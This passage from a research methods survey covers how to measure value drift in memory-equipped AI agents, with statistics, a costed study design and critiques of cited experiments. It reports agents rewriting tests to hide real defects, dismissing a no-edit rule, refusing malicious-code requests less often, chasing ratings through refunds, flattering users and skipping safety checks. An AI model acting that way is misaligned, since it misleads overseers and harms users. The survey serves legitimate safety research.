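Each arm $a$ has its own starting level $\mu_a$ and slope $\beta_a$. The term $u_i$ accounts for differences in difficulty between dilemmas, and $b_r$ and $s_r$ allow each agent $r$ its own level and slope. Leaving out $s_r$ would make the difference between arms look far more certain than it is.

Fits of such models can set the variation between clusters to zero and so hide the clustering altogether, as Mandujano Reyes (2026) describes in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*. If a fit estimates exactly zero variation between agents, researchers should go back to fitting one slope per agent.

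The random-walk account predicts a growing spread between agents, which an average slope cannot test. About 18 agents are enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the standard deviation between agents, provided that test noise is small compared with the spread.

### Looking at the results before the end

If researchers test for a difference at all twelve measurement points, each time at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46 per cent, if the tests were independent. Tests on the same agents overlap, so the probability is lower, but still above 5 per cent. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, six overlapping comparisons gave a false alarm 19 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for independent ones.

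One remedy is to check the data for technical faults as often as necessary but run the main test only once, at the end. Another is to divide the 5 per cent significance threshold equally among the twelve tests, so that each must reach 0.42 per cent. This keeps the overall risk of a false positive at or below 5 per cent but makes real drift harder to detect.

A sequential test allows researchers to stop a study whenever the evidence is strong enough. One kind works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that experience has no effect. Suppose matched pairs of agents finish the study one after another, and in each pair one agent was praised for speed and the other for layout. The researchers start with 1 unit and bet half their holding on each pair that the speed agent will have the lower disclosure score. A win multiplies the holding by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If experience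 has no effect, each agent is equally likely to score lower, so the bets are fair and the probability that the holding ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. Eight wins in a row would bring the holding to 25.6, and the study could stop.

The guarantee requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before. Because answers within a block of questions are related, *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) bets on the average score of each independent block. In a drift study the block is a pair of agents, so twelve monthly scores from one pair don't count as twelve bets. Switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't always solve the problem either. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, Bayes factors are unaffected by the choice of stopping point only under specific conditions.

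Choosing which result to emphasise after seeing the data has much the same effect as looking at the data repeatedly. Kaplan tested seven traits in a preliminary run, and one of the two that moved most clearly dropped by about 18 points. With new questions on the same trait, the drop was 12 points. A result chosen because it is large is usually partly luck, so researchers should exclude pilot agents from the main analysis and write new test items. Before the main study starts, they should publish the target value, the main comparison, the number of agents, the stopping rule and the grounds for excluding an agent. They can still report any analysis they think of later as exploratory.

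### Sudden changes

Researchers can tell sudden changes from gradual ones only by looking at individual agents' trajectories, which are noisy. If an agent's score drops once, halfway through twelve tests, and is otherwise constant, a straight line still explains 76 per cent of the variation. With 4 points of noise in each score, even a 10-point drop in a single agent differs from a steady decline by only about two standard errors.

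A change-point test searches for the date that best divides a series into a "before" and an "after". If researchers already know that a step came halfway through, they can reliably detect a step as small as 6.5 points. If they have to consider all eleven possible dates, a cautious correction raises that minimum to about 8.5 points, and a step just before the last test has to be much larger to be detected. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) requires at least three runs on each side of a boundary and treats the boundary as only a candidate unless another measure changes too.

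Alarms on single agents can perform very badly. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set detectors to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time. In a replay of recorded sessions, the best detector caught 6.7 per cent of the changes, hardly more than chance. In another part of the study, conversations meant to be stable deteriorated on their own, so for one measure most detectors had no threshold that kept false alarms down to 5 per cent.

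Researchers who save an agent's state after every session can go back and test any earlier state. If the agent's score drops between two tests ten sessions apart, they can test the state saved halfway between, then keep halving the remaining gap, and find the session where the drop occurred in about four rounds. With 400 answers per state, the noise in each score is only 2 points. The new answers also show whether the drop was real.

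Testing an agent with only a few queries gives an imprecise estimate of how often it answers unsafely. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports a sudden collapse in a single service agent, which the researchers tested with ten queries every ten rounds. If 2 of 10 answers are unsafe, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. After a test with no unsafe answers, the next test would need at least 5 in 10 for the rise to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A full collapse could produce a rise that large, but these results can't reliably distinguish a sudden collapse from a few rounds of steady decline, or show how often other agents would collapse. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this setting is hard to scale up for statistical significance.

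### Rare behaviour and claims that nothing changed

An agent that conceals a loss once in 200 jobs could do serious harm and still pass most tests. When $n$ independent trials produce no cases, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for samples larger than 30. If 300 trials produce no cases, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 per cent.

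Here too, the trials have to be independent. If 300 trials come from ten agents and $\rho$ is 0.2, they provide only as much information as 44 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 7 per cent. If concealment is a habit that an agent either has or lacks, the sample size is ten, and even if none of the ten conceal, up to 26 per cent of such agents could.

A non-significant difference is also weak evidence of stability, because a small study may miss a large change. To claim that values held, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest change they would consider unimportant, and can claim equivalence if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within that margin of zero. Suppose one arm scores 2 points lower than the other, with a standard error of 3. The difference is not significant, but the interval runs from −6.9 to 2.9, so the study cannot rule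 out a 5-point decline.

If the true difference is zero, a study needs about $17.1/m^2$ agents per arm for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence, where $m$ is the margin in standard deviations. That is 48 agents per arm for a margin of 0.6 and 428 for 0.2, slightly more than a study needs to detect a difference of the same size.

An equivalence result applies only to the conditions tested. In Kaplan's medical-advice experiment, advice that was three-quarters harmful changed one trait by −1.2 points compared with sound advice. The 95 per cent interval was −3.2 to 1.4, which is within a 5-point margin. But with reasoning switched off, the same model was 30 points worse. A claim of stability also needs a limit on how much agents differ from one another.

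### A budgeted design

The following study would test whether praise for speed, acting through memory alone, makes bookkeeping agents less willing to disclose problems. With the values of $\tau$, $\sigma$ and $\Delta$ above, it needs 49 agents per arm, and starting with 55 allows for losing a tenth to technical faults.

The study has 55 agents praised for speed, 55 praised for layout and 10 frozen twins. Ten twins are enough because their slopes vary only through test noise. Comparing the speed arm with the twins is slightly more precise than comparing the speed and layout arms.

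Each agent works for 110 sessions. Researchers test a disposable copy at release and after every ten sessions, using 50 target dilemmas in both orders and 50 comparison dilemmas. At a disclosure rate of 80 per cent, 100 answers have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$, or 4 percentage points. The agents then work ten more sessions without praise and take the choice tests again, to show whether any change lasts. Five copies of each agent then do each of the battery's four jobs: the month-end accounts, the correction, the delivery plan and the skill check. All agents are identical at release, so 100 copies of the released agent can supply the baseline for each job.

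The prices below are illustrative: $1 for a work session or job test, 1 cent for a dilemma and $40 for an hour of human work.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with 20 learning agents | 2,200 sessions and 48,000 answers | $2,680 |
| Main work | 13,200 sessions | $13,200 |
| Work without praise | 1,200 sessions | $1,200 |
| Choice tests | 312,000 answers | $3,120 |
| Job tests | 2,800 runs | $2,800 |
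| Reserve for testing saved states | 200,000 answers | $2,000 |
| Two people checking 400 transcripts | 80 hours | $3,200 |
| Total | | $28,200 |

The main test is run once, after session 110, and compares the average slopes of the two large arms. It has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6.6-point difference between the arms in how much they change over the study. If there is no true difference, it has the same chance of ruling out a difference of about 7 points or more. If none of 49 agents praised for speed hides the discrepancy in the month-end accounts, up to 6 per cent of such agents might still hide it.

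$\tau$ is the least certain figure in the plan, because a standard deviation estimated from twenty pilot agents is typically off by about 17 per cent and can be off by twice that. If $\tau$ is actually 1.3, the study's chance of detecting the difference falls from 80 to about 60 per cent, and restoring it to 80 per cent would take 79 agents per arm. Researchers should therefore calculate the sample size for several plausible values of $\tau$ and budget for one of the higher ones.

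A laboratory with a quarter of the money could run ten agents in each of the three arms. It could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, so it would catch a fall like the bookkeeping agent's 18 points but miss most smaller changes.

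## Planting memories to find the largest change memory can cause

Before running 110 work sessions per agent, researchers can write the memories themselves. They write the notes that months of bookkeeping under pressure might have left, put them in a fresh agent's store as if they came from experience, and run the test battery the same day. These notes are called seeded memory.

If the planted notes change the score, the test battery can detect an effect of memory. If even a large number of blunt notes doesn't change it, the weaker notes that ordinary work produces probably won't either, and researchers can postpone the expensive study.

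### Writing and placing the notes

The notes should differ in how openly they tell the agent what to do. For the bookkeeping agent, the range might look like this:

| Kind of note | Example |
|---|---|
| Placebo | The owner has moved the filing cabinets to the back office. |
| Incident | Queried a £310 gap in the March accounts. Filed two days late, and the owner asked why. |
| Trait | The owner is impatient and hates waiting for anything. |
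| Preference | The owner likes accounts on time and finds queries annoying. |
| Own verdict | Looking back, chasing small gaps has done more harm than good. |
| Instruction | File on the last day of the month even if a gap is unexplained. |

The instruction is there only for calibration, since an agent that follows it is just obeying. If the score doesn't move even with the instruction, either the agent never read the note or the battery doesn't work.

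A memory's effect can depend heavily on how explicit it is. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six current models questions about the American midterm elections, ten fixed search results for each question, and either no memory or a short note about the user. A sentence saying that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A sentence identifying the user as a Republican had a subtler effect, roughly equal to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Neither naming an occupation that correlates with party nor adding a placebo note about a houseplant had a significant effect.

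A memory identifying the user as a Democrat produced no significant shift compared with no memory, perhaps because the models' sources already leaned left. A drift study should therefore plant notes that push in both directions.

Every set of notes also needs a neutral set of the same size for comparison. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, asked five models about 100 everyday decisions and counted the answers that left out something the user needed to know. With only the basic facts in memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out such information in 16 per cent of answers. Adding notes that described the user as anxious and bad with numbers raised the figure to 38 per cent. Adding three irrelevant lines instead raised it to 28 per cent, so more than half of the apparent effect of the anxious notes came from having extra lines, regardless of their content.

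Researchers should put the notes through the agent's normal memory system, because a note pasted into the instructions skips steps that could weaken or distort it. Hagar's software separates four of these steps: what the records contain, which ones the system retrieves, how it words them, and how they reach the model. Logs of each step show whether a planted note reached the model, but the agent may still ignore it. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), even the best systems acted on no more than two-thirds of the user preferences they had remembered, so a null result may mean only that the agent did not use the note.

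The tests should include both tasks related to the notes and unrelated tasks. Notes about late accounts may well affect how the agent handles the next month's accounts. If they also make the agent keep quiet about a fault in a delivery plan, memory can cause changes that spread to unrelated tasks, as value drift requires.

### What planted memories have changed

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* introduces MEMDRIFT, a benchmark that tests whether notes about a user's private life change how an agent does a professional job. It has 105 scenarios in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. In each, the agent calls a tool and chooses its settings. In one scenario, the notes mention that the user skims novels, and the agent must choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. Each biased set of notes contains five or six that show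 a single trait, such as impatience or thrift. The score is the share of critical settings that move from their no-memory value to a worse one.

All eight models made worse choices with the biased notes, scoring from 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral notes of similar length and detail. The scenarios are worst cases by design, because a model rewrote them over four rounds to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. That suits a search for the largest effect, but the scores don't measure how often ordinary notes would cause as much drift.

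Some of the effect came from words that the notes shared with the tool's settings. The model that wrote the notes could see the settings, and a note might use a word such as "quick" that was also a setting's name. When the researchers paired each set of notes with a different scenario and checked that the two shared no such words, 85 per cent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41 per cent for GPT-5.4. Planted notes should therefore avoid the wording of the test items.

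The researchers also had simulated users mention their habits in conversation, and let three widely used memory systems select what to store and retrieve. The effect on GPT-5.4 was then 60 to 83 per cent as large as when the notes went straight into its instructions, and the effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro was 80 to 92 per cent as large. The systems often dropped the personal context of a remark and stored it as a general rule. However, the researchers had scripted the conversations so that the habits would survive summarising, and a passing remark might not.

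*DRIFTLENS* uses 422 questions with no single right answer and assigns each step of a model's written reasoning to one of 11 categories of value. It then measures how much the sequence of categories changes when memory contains a fact about the user, such as age or disability, that human raters judged irrelevant. Across four models and ten kinds of fact, the changes were roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, all clearly larger than those caused by meaningless additions to the prompt.

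These figures are distances, so a model that starts to reason more about preventing harm can get the same score as one that starts to reason less about it. The final answers also often remained plausible. The results are good evidence that a stray fact in memory affects the reasons a model gives for its advice, but a study of value drift needs a measure of which way the agent's choices moved.

The planted histories in *Your Agent May Misevolve* most closely imitate experience on the job. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent six past episodes, three successes and three failures, with the feedback it had supposedly received. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose an action that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. When a user had been shot,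 one medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, none of the seven models chose harmful actions like these.

This contrast probably overstates the effect of the experience itself. In the customer-service version, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more and listed how often each action had achieved it, so an agent that pursued a high score was partly doing what the prompt implied. There was also no neutral history for comparison. A good one would keep the same six episodes but change the feedback so that the harmful action no longer scored best.

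The scoring may also partly explain the zero for agents without memory. The researchers asked a judge model whether the agent's memory of earlier interactions had led it to an inappropriate decision. If they asked the same question about agents without memory, the answer could hardly be yes. Human judges also checked the responses, but the cleaner method is to ask only whether the action was appropriate, without telling the judge which condition it came from.

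Telling the models to treat the memories as reference material and decide independently cut the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent, but much of the memories' effect remained.

### Plotting response against dose

A single comparison between planted and neutral notes doesn't show how the effect grows. For part of MEMDRIFT, the researchers kept the number of notes fixed and varied the share that were biased. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score jumped from 0.07 with no biased notes to 0.88 when a quarter of them were biased, and then barely changed. GPT-5.4 rose steadily to 0.31 when all of them were biased. (In the main results, the same model scored 0.48 on the same 21 scenarios with fully biased notes, so the height of its curve is uncertain.)

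For a model like Gemini, one or two notes in a small store are enough to cause the change, so researchers running a study with many sessions would mostly be waiting for the right note to appear. A model like GPT-5.4 is a better subject for research on gradual change.

The curve can also stay flat for a long time and then rise. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed small open models up to 128 example answers from a particular persona and measured how likely they were to answer in the same way. They treat each example as evidence that shifts the model's belief about which persona to adopt, with later examples counting for less. In simplified form, the probability after $N$ examples is

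$$p(N) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + gN^{1-\alpha})}}$$

where $b$ reflects the model's starting inclination, $g$ the strength of each example, and $\alpha$ how quickly extra examples lose force. Predictions from their model had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

If $b = -5$, $g = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability is 0.7 per cent with no examples, 5 per cent with four, 27 per cent with 16 and 95 per cent with 64. A researcher who stopped at four would see almost no change. Notes in a memory store differ from example answers, but their effect could also jump late, which is a good reason to test widely spaced doses, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64 notes, instead of one to five.

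Real memory stores also contain much irrelevant material. Cahyono hid one line about the user among 18 ordinary entries. A stated preference for short answers kept at least 70 per cent of its effect in four of the five models and about half in Gemini. For the anxious traits, a clear effect remained in GLM-5.3 Flash but not in Gemini or DeepSeek V4 Pro. A trait note may therefore have a larger effect in an otherwise empty store than in one filled over months of work.

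### Whether the largest planted effect is an upper bound

The strongest planted note shows the largest change memory can cause only if it is at least as powerful as anything the agent would write for itself, and nobody can be sure that it is. MEMDRIFT's notes were tuned to GPT-5.2, which scored 0.41, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 with the same notes. Tuning them to that model might have raised Sonnet's score further.

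People are also poor at guessing which memories will change an agent's behavior. In one test by Liang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 never chose the user's poem over a rival in 40 replies without memory. When its memory included a note that the user had stopped showing people their knitting after feeling picked apart, it chose the user's poem every time, though there were only four replies. An experimenter trying to make an agent flatter people's poetry would probably not think to plant a memory about knitting.

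Earlier conversations can affect an agent more than an explicit statement of what the user wants. In four of the five models in Cahyono's study, two earlier turns in which the user complained about long answers had a larger effect than a stored preference for short ones. GPT-6 Luna left out something important in 33 per cent of its answers after the complaints, compared with 12 per cent after the stored preference. Researchers should therefore plant some whole episodes, with the owner's actual messages, as well as summaries.

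Another worry is that an agent may trust notes it wrote itself more than notes from someone else. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models' next words are more predictable after their own text than after text by other models. Models evidently respond to the difference, but this doesn't show that they trust their own text more.

Cahyono's results give some reassurance. After a chat in which the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers, the models nearly always recorded it, and their later answers left out important points in 7 to 29 per cent of cases. With the experimenter's own notes about an anxious user, the range was 10 to 38 per cent, and every model's rate was higher. But those notes also said that detailed health or money information overwhelmed the user, which gave the models a more direct reason to leave things out. A fairer test would take notes that a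 working agent had written, have another model reword them without changing the content, and compare the two versions in fresh copies of the agent.

Memory can also compound. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has a 10 per cent chance of leaving out a query in its first session, each omission earns praise, and each resulting note raises the chance by 2 percentage points. The expected chance then grows by 2 per cent of itself per session, to

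$$0.10 \times 1.02^{40} \approx 0.22$$

after 40 sessions and 0.49 after 80. By then the agent has about 19 such notes on average. An experiment that planted only six would reproduce the position at session 40 and badly underestimate what came later. Planting 20 or more would fix this, provided the notes stayed of the same kind. It would not help if the agent began to write something new, such as a general principle drawn from its earlier notes. And no planted note can put a limit on what training the weights might do.

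A large effect can also be misleading, because an agent that acts on a planted preference may be obeying it as an instruction. MEMDRIFT offers some direct evidence of this. It identified the direction in which Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity moved when researchers explicitly told the model to favour speed, thrift or another of the traits, and found that biased notes moved the activity the same way. Pushing the activity back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. The model seems to have treated a remark about someone's habits much like an order.

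Trait notes request nothing, so they avoid the most obvious form of obedience. In Cahyono's study, anxious traits increased omissions by 7 to 12 percentage points compared with irrelevant lines in three of the five models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's written reasoning often shows it deciding to spare an anxious user the details, which reflects a belief about what the user needs. Labelling the notes as a previous employer's, as in the borrowed-memory control, would help to separate obedience from a change in what the agent favours. But because the experimenters wrote the notes, no result can show that ordinary work would have produced the same change.

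### When to move on to real work

A seeded test of the bookkeeping agent could use 40 separately written sets of each of four kinds of note: incidents, traits, preferences and the agent's own verdicts. Each set would count as one independent unit, as each agent does in the full study. Each memory store would hold 64 notes, of which 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 would concern punctuality and the rest would be neutral. Posing 50 dilemmas in both orders would produce 80,000 answers and cost $800 at the earlier illustrative prices. Running the month-end accounts and the delivery plan once with 0 punctuality notes and once with 64, for each set, would add $640. Checking the notes for 20 hours would add $800, bringing the total to $2,240, about 8 per cent of the cost of the full study.

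If the effect varies between sets with a standard deviation of 10 points, 40 sets can reliably detect an average effect of about 4.4 points. The result for the incident notes matters most, because ordinary work is certain to leave records of that kind. The full study is worth running if these notes lower disclosure by at least 6.6 points at a dose the agent could reach in 110 sessions, and the placebo and neutral notes do not. That threshold is the smallest difference the full study can reliably detect. An effect on the delivery plan would strengthen the case for running it.

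If only stated preferences change the score, researchers next need to find out whether a working agent would ever write them down. They can run the 20-agent pilot, read the agents' notes, and plant copies of what they find.

If only the instruction has an effect, researchers should check the retrieval logs and try whole episodes before they conclude that memory has little effect. The 90 per cent confidence interval for every kind of note must also lie within 6.6 points of zero. With that evidence, they would do better to spend the money on agents whose weights change.

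## Letting memory build up from ordinary work

Researchers have to let an agent fill its own memory to find out whether ordinary work would produce notes like the planted ones. The agent does a long series of everyday tasks, stores what it judges useful, and reads some of these notes in later sessions. The researchers choose the tasks, the users' reactions and the program that manages the memory, but they never write or edit the notes.

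### Where a change can enter

Suppose the owner of the small firm tells the bookkeeping agent in April, "Don't hold up the accounts over £310 this time, the bank needs them on Friday." The remark can affect a decision in September only if the agent saves it, summaries keep its gist, the memory program retrieves it, and the agent thinks it applies. Each of these steps can also distort the remark.

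Selection alone can produce a trend. Suppose the agent finds small discrepancies in many sessions and queries half of them, filing on time in the other half. Users react well to 80 per cent of the on-time filings and 20 per cent of the queries, and the program keeps only episodes that went down well. On-time filings then make up 80 per cent of the store. If the agent copied stored episodes at random the next month, and that month's store replaced the old one, the share would rise to 94 per cent and then to 98. In general,

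$$\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}} = \frac{k_{\text{file}}}{k_{\text{query}}}\cdot\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of on-time filings in month $n$, and $k_{\text{file}}$ and $k_{\text{query}}$ are the chances that the program keeps each kind of episode. Every stored episode in this example is accurate.

Real agents also copy, though less exactly. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output often closely resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. An agent therefore repeats old mistakes, stores the results, and learns from those too. Some episodes that look successful also turn out to be poor examples for later tasks. Xiong and colleagues suggest using the results of later tasks to judge the quality of stored memories, which needs no extra labelling.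 This works well when a task has a right answer, but when the result is a client's approval, it would favour notes that please clients and could itself cause drift.

Summarising adds errors of its own. A program that periodically condenses its notes might turn the owner's remark into "Owner wants accounts on time and dislikes queries about small sums." If each rewrite has a 5 per cent chance of dropping the words that tie a note to one occasion, only $0.95^{20} \approx 36$ per cent of such notes still have those words after 20 rewrites. A program that keeps only the latest version can't restore them, so notes tend to get broader. Researchers can measure this by running the rewriting program repeatedly on a fixed set of notes, without giving the agent new work, and then testing fresh copies of the agent with the rewritten notes.

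Many memory programs retrieve notes that resemble the current task. The agent will then see a note about late accounts when it handles late accounts, but rarely when it plans deliveries. A null result on the delivery plan might mean only that the agent never saw the note. Researchers should run tasks unrelated to the note twice, once with normal retrieval and once with the whole memory loaded. The first run shows what would happen at work, and the second shows whether the agent would apply the note if it read it.

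The position of the notes in the prompt seems to matter less. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tested web-browsing agents with conflicting memories and found the same pattern of harm whether the memory was in the system prompt or below each page the agent read. The harm depended on tasks being long enough for it to spread from step to step, so a set of single-question dilemmas could miss it.

### Harmless requests that became rules

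Liang and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on how agents write and apply their own notes. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the lesson of the original session holds, $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the situations that the memory covers as worded, and $\mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)$ those in which agent $\pi$ acts on it. The agent has overgeneralised in writing if

$$\mathrm{sc}(m)\setminus \mathrm{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

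and in reading if it acts on the memory in a situation outside $\mathrm{sc}(m)$. A raw transcript covers exactly what the session covered, so any unwarranted action after reading one is a reading error.

In the confirmation experiments described earlier, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during small coding chores, and a model judge rated 93 per cent of the notes the agents then wrote as broader than the instruction. On everyday-life tasks, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the required check in 34 per cent of episodes after reading a transcript and in 79 per cent after reading its own note, so both kinds of error contributed. Even notes the judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79 per cent of episodes, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest.

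A variant of this experiment produced the closest published result to the change predicted for the bookkeeping agent. The user added "you should prioritize speed here" when requesting a chore. Only 32 of 575 notes tied this priority to the task at hand, and most recorded it as a standing goal. With these notes in memory, Sonnet 4.6 skipped required checks in 51 to 72 per cent of unrelated, high-stakes episodes and Opus 4.7 in 13 to 28 per cent, while both almost never did so without memory. But an agent that thinks this particular user always wants speed would behave the same way, and the borrowed-memory control could test whether this explains the result.

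In other experiments, users either described a painful event and asked for kindness, or complained that lenient feedback had let them down. The agents later judged the users' mathematics, arguments and poems. After the requests for kindness, Opus 4.7 missed 22 per cent of wrong solutions, up from 16, and all five Claude models chose the user's weaker poem more often, by 26 to 35 percentage points. After the complaints, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent. The two kinds of note pushed the same models in opposite directions, so neither the presence of notes nor a general loss of standards can explain the results. The agents had turned a request made on one bad day into a rule about how to treat that user, which is an overgeneralised habit rather than a new value.

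Only the study's software-test experiments varied the number of sessions. In each session, the code was correct and read-only, the test for it was out of date, and updating the test was the right repair. The agent maintained its own note throughout. It then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was broken. In one, for example, a permission check gave strangers administrator rights. The table shows how often the agent changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect.

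| Model | No memory | 1 session | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 15 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 52.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 69.8% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

Opus 4.7 looks most like a model that changes with experience, since one session had no visible effect and five had a large one. But each figure after "No memory" is based on only six notes, so one or two unusual notes could explain Opus 4.8's rise and fall, and even the curve for Opus 4.7 is uncertain.

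A mistaken belief explains much of this behaviour. The notes typically recorded that the read-only code was authoritative and the test should follow it, which had been true in every earlier session. In about four out of five altered tests, the agent changed the expected answer to match the faulty output, which had been the correct repair before. But in one example, Opus 4.7 evidently knew the code was wrong, because it described the defect as a real security bug. It still rewrote the test, citing the repository's conventions.

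The habit could also override an explicit prohibition. ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, and its instructions forbid changing the tests. After ten sessions of legitimate repairs, Opus 4.8's cheating rate on these tasks rose from 29 to 74 per cent. In one run, Sonnet 5 dismissed the prohibition as boilerplate because its notes contained ten similar cases. Breaking a rule because of past experience goes beyond misremembering a user's wishes. But these tasks still involve repairing code that fails a test, so they don't show that the agent would cut corners in other kinds of work.

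These sessions were short and scripted, the system prompt included a reminder to keep a note, and the program loaded the whole memory at the start of each test. The experiments therefore examine in detail how the agent writes and applies memories, but they don't test retrieval and provide little evidence about what months of varied work would leave in memory.

### A coding agent that refused less

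*Your Agent May Misevolve* reports a change in behaviour on tasks less similar to the original work. The researchers ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work through 50 real software problems for three rounds. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the resulting memory.

With memory, the model's refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent of the requests, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The agent also solved 60 per cent of a set of software problems, up from 46, so a developer who looked only at performance would have considered the memory an improvement.

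Fixing bugs has little in common with declining to write malware, and the work did not reward the agent for complying with harmful requests. The result is therefore the best candidate here for something broader than a habit. Even so, three features of the design make it hard to interpret:

- The prompt that delivered the memory invited the model to use past strategies to complete the current task, while the baseline prompt was one line about being a helpful coding assistant. That invitation may have encouraged compliance by itself.
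- The memory made the prompt longer, and Hadeliya and colleagues found that length alone can sharply raise or lower refusal rates.
- All the responses with memory came from the product of a single run, so in the terms used earlier the study has one independent unit.

The researchers' attempted remedy supports the first of these concerns. When they told the model to treat the memories as reference only and decide for itself, refusals recovered to 66.9 per cent and successful attacks fell to 13.1 per cent. Such a short instruction would probably not restore a value the model had really lost. However, most of the fall in refusals remains unexplained. A better experiment would run the agent ten or more times from the start, put each memory in the same wrapper, and compare the memories with equally long strategies from another kind of work. Measuring refusals after each round would also show whether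 they fell gradually.

### A service agent that learned to give refunds

The same paper followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. In each round, a simulated customer described a problem or asked about a policy, and the agent chose an action, such as explaining the policy or issuing a refund. An evaluator then gave a score and a comment, which went into the agent's memory. The rate of unsafe choices was steady until round 60, when it jumped. The logs show that shortly before the jump, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, after which it came to associate refunds with high ratings.

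The memory program may have made the jump more likely. It showed the agent a success rate for each action, along with examples of past successes and failures. If the agent had tried refunds only once or twice, a single high rating would have put them near the top of the list, ahead of an action that had worked in 30 of 40 attempts. Researchers could test this by showing the number of attempts beside each rate. They could also restore the memory from round 50 and replay the next ten rounds with a poor rating for that one refund.

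It is unclear how refunds were rated, because the evaluator prompt printed with this experiment belongs to a different scenario, in which a customer buying a drone gives high marks only if the salesperson lies about it. Anyone repeating the service experiment would have to write new rules for rating refunds, and those rules would largely determine what the agent learned. The agent's instructions were also to always put customer satisfaction first, although they mentioned company policy too. Issuing refunds to earn high ratings is therefore reward-seeking that the instructions partly encouraged. To show value drift, the agent would also have to favour pleasing people over other considerations in work without ratings.

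### Rewards kept in the context

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) claim in *Alignment Tipping Process* that experience can shift an agent from the behaviour its developers trained to whatever behaviour its surroundings reward. They trained some of their models beforehand to behave as intended, then kept the weights fixed while the agents read a growing record of their own decisions and rewards. The change they report therefore came entirely from the context.

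In the single-agent experiment, models solved zero to five easy mathematics problems and then a hard one, choosing each time between running code and reasoning unaided. Code cost 0.7 units and reasoning 0.2, and a correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2. A model that could solve the easy problems either way therefore made 0.5 with code and 1.0 without. On the hard problems, the share of attempts that used code fell as follows:

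| Model | No easy problems first | Five easy problems first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with rewards for using code | 57.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% |

Prior training gave no lasting protection, and the specially trained model's accuracy on hard problems also fell, from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent. But the results show little sign of a tipping point. The Qwen models' use of code declined fairly steadily, while nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's decline came after a single easy problem.

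Giving up code may also have been consistent with the agents' system prompt, which told them to maximise reward. The design set the reward for a hard problem at 5.0 and deducted an extra 0.5 units for using code, so code was worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. But the example prompt contains a hard problem with a stated reward of 1.2, which raises that threshold to 42 points. A model that trusted the prompt would often have been right not to use code. The experiment shows how quickly a record of rewards changes an agent's strategy, but the agents had been instructed to seek reward, and the record did not have to carry over into a new session.

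A second experiment had eight agents repeatedly decide whether to "collude". In the example prompt, this means investing in a shared pool that increases everyone's capital if enough agents join, which most people would call cooperation. Over three rounds, joining became more common when two or four participants were enough and less common when six or eight were needed. Behaviour therefore shifted in the direction of the pay-off, as the deployment-rewards account predicts. The design usefully included conditions in which the pay-off favoured not joining.

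### Newer models

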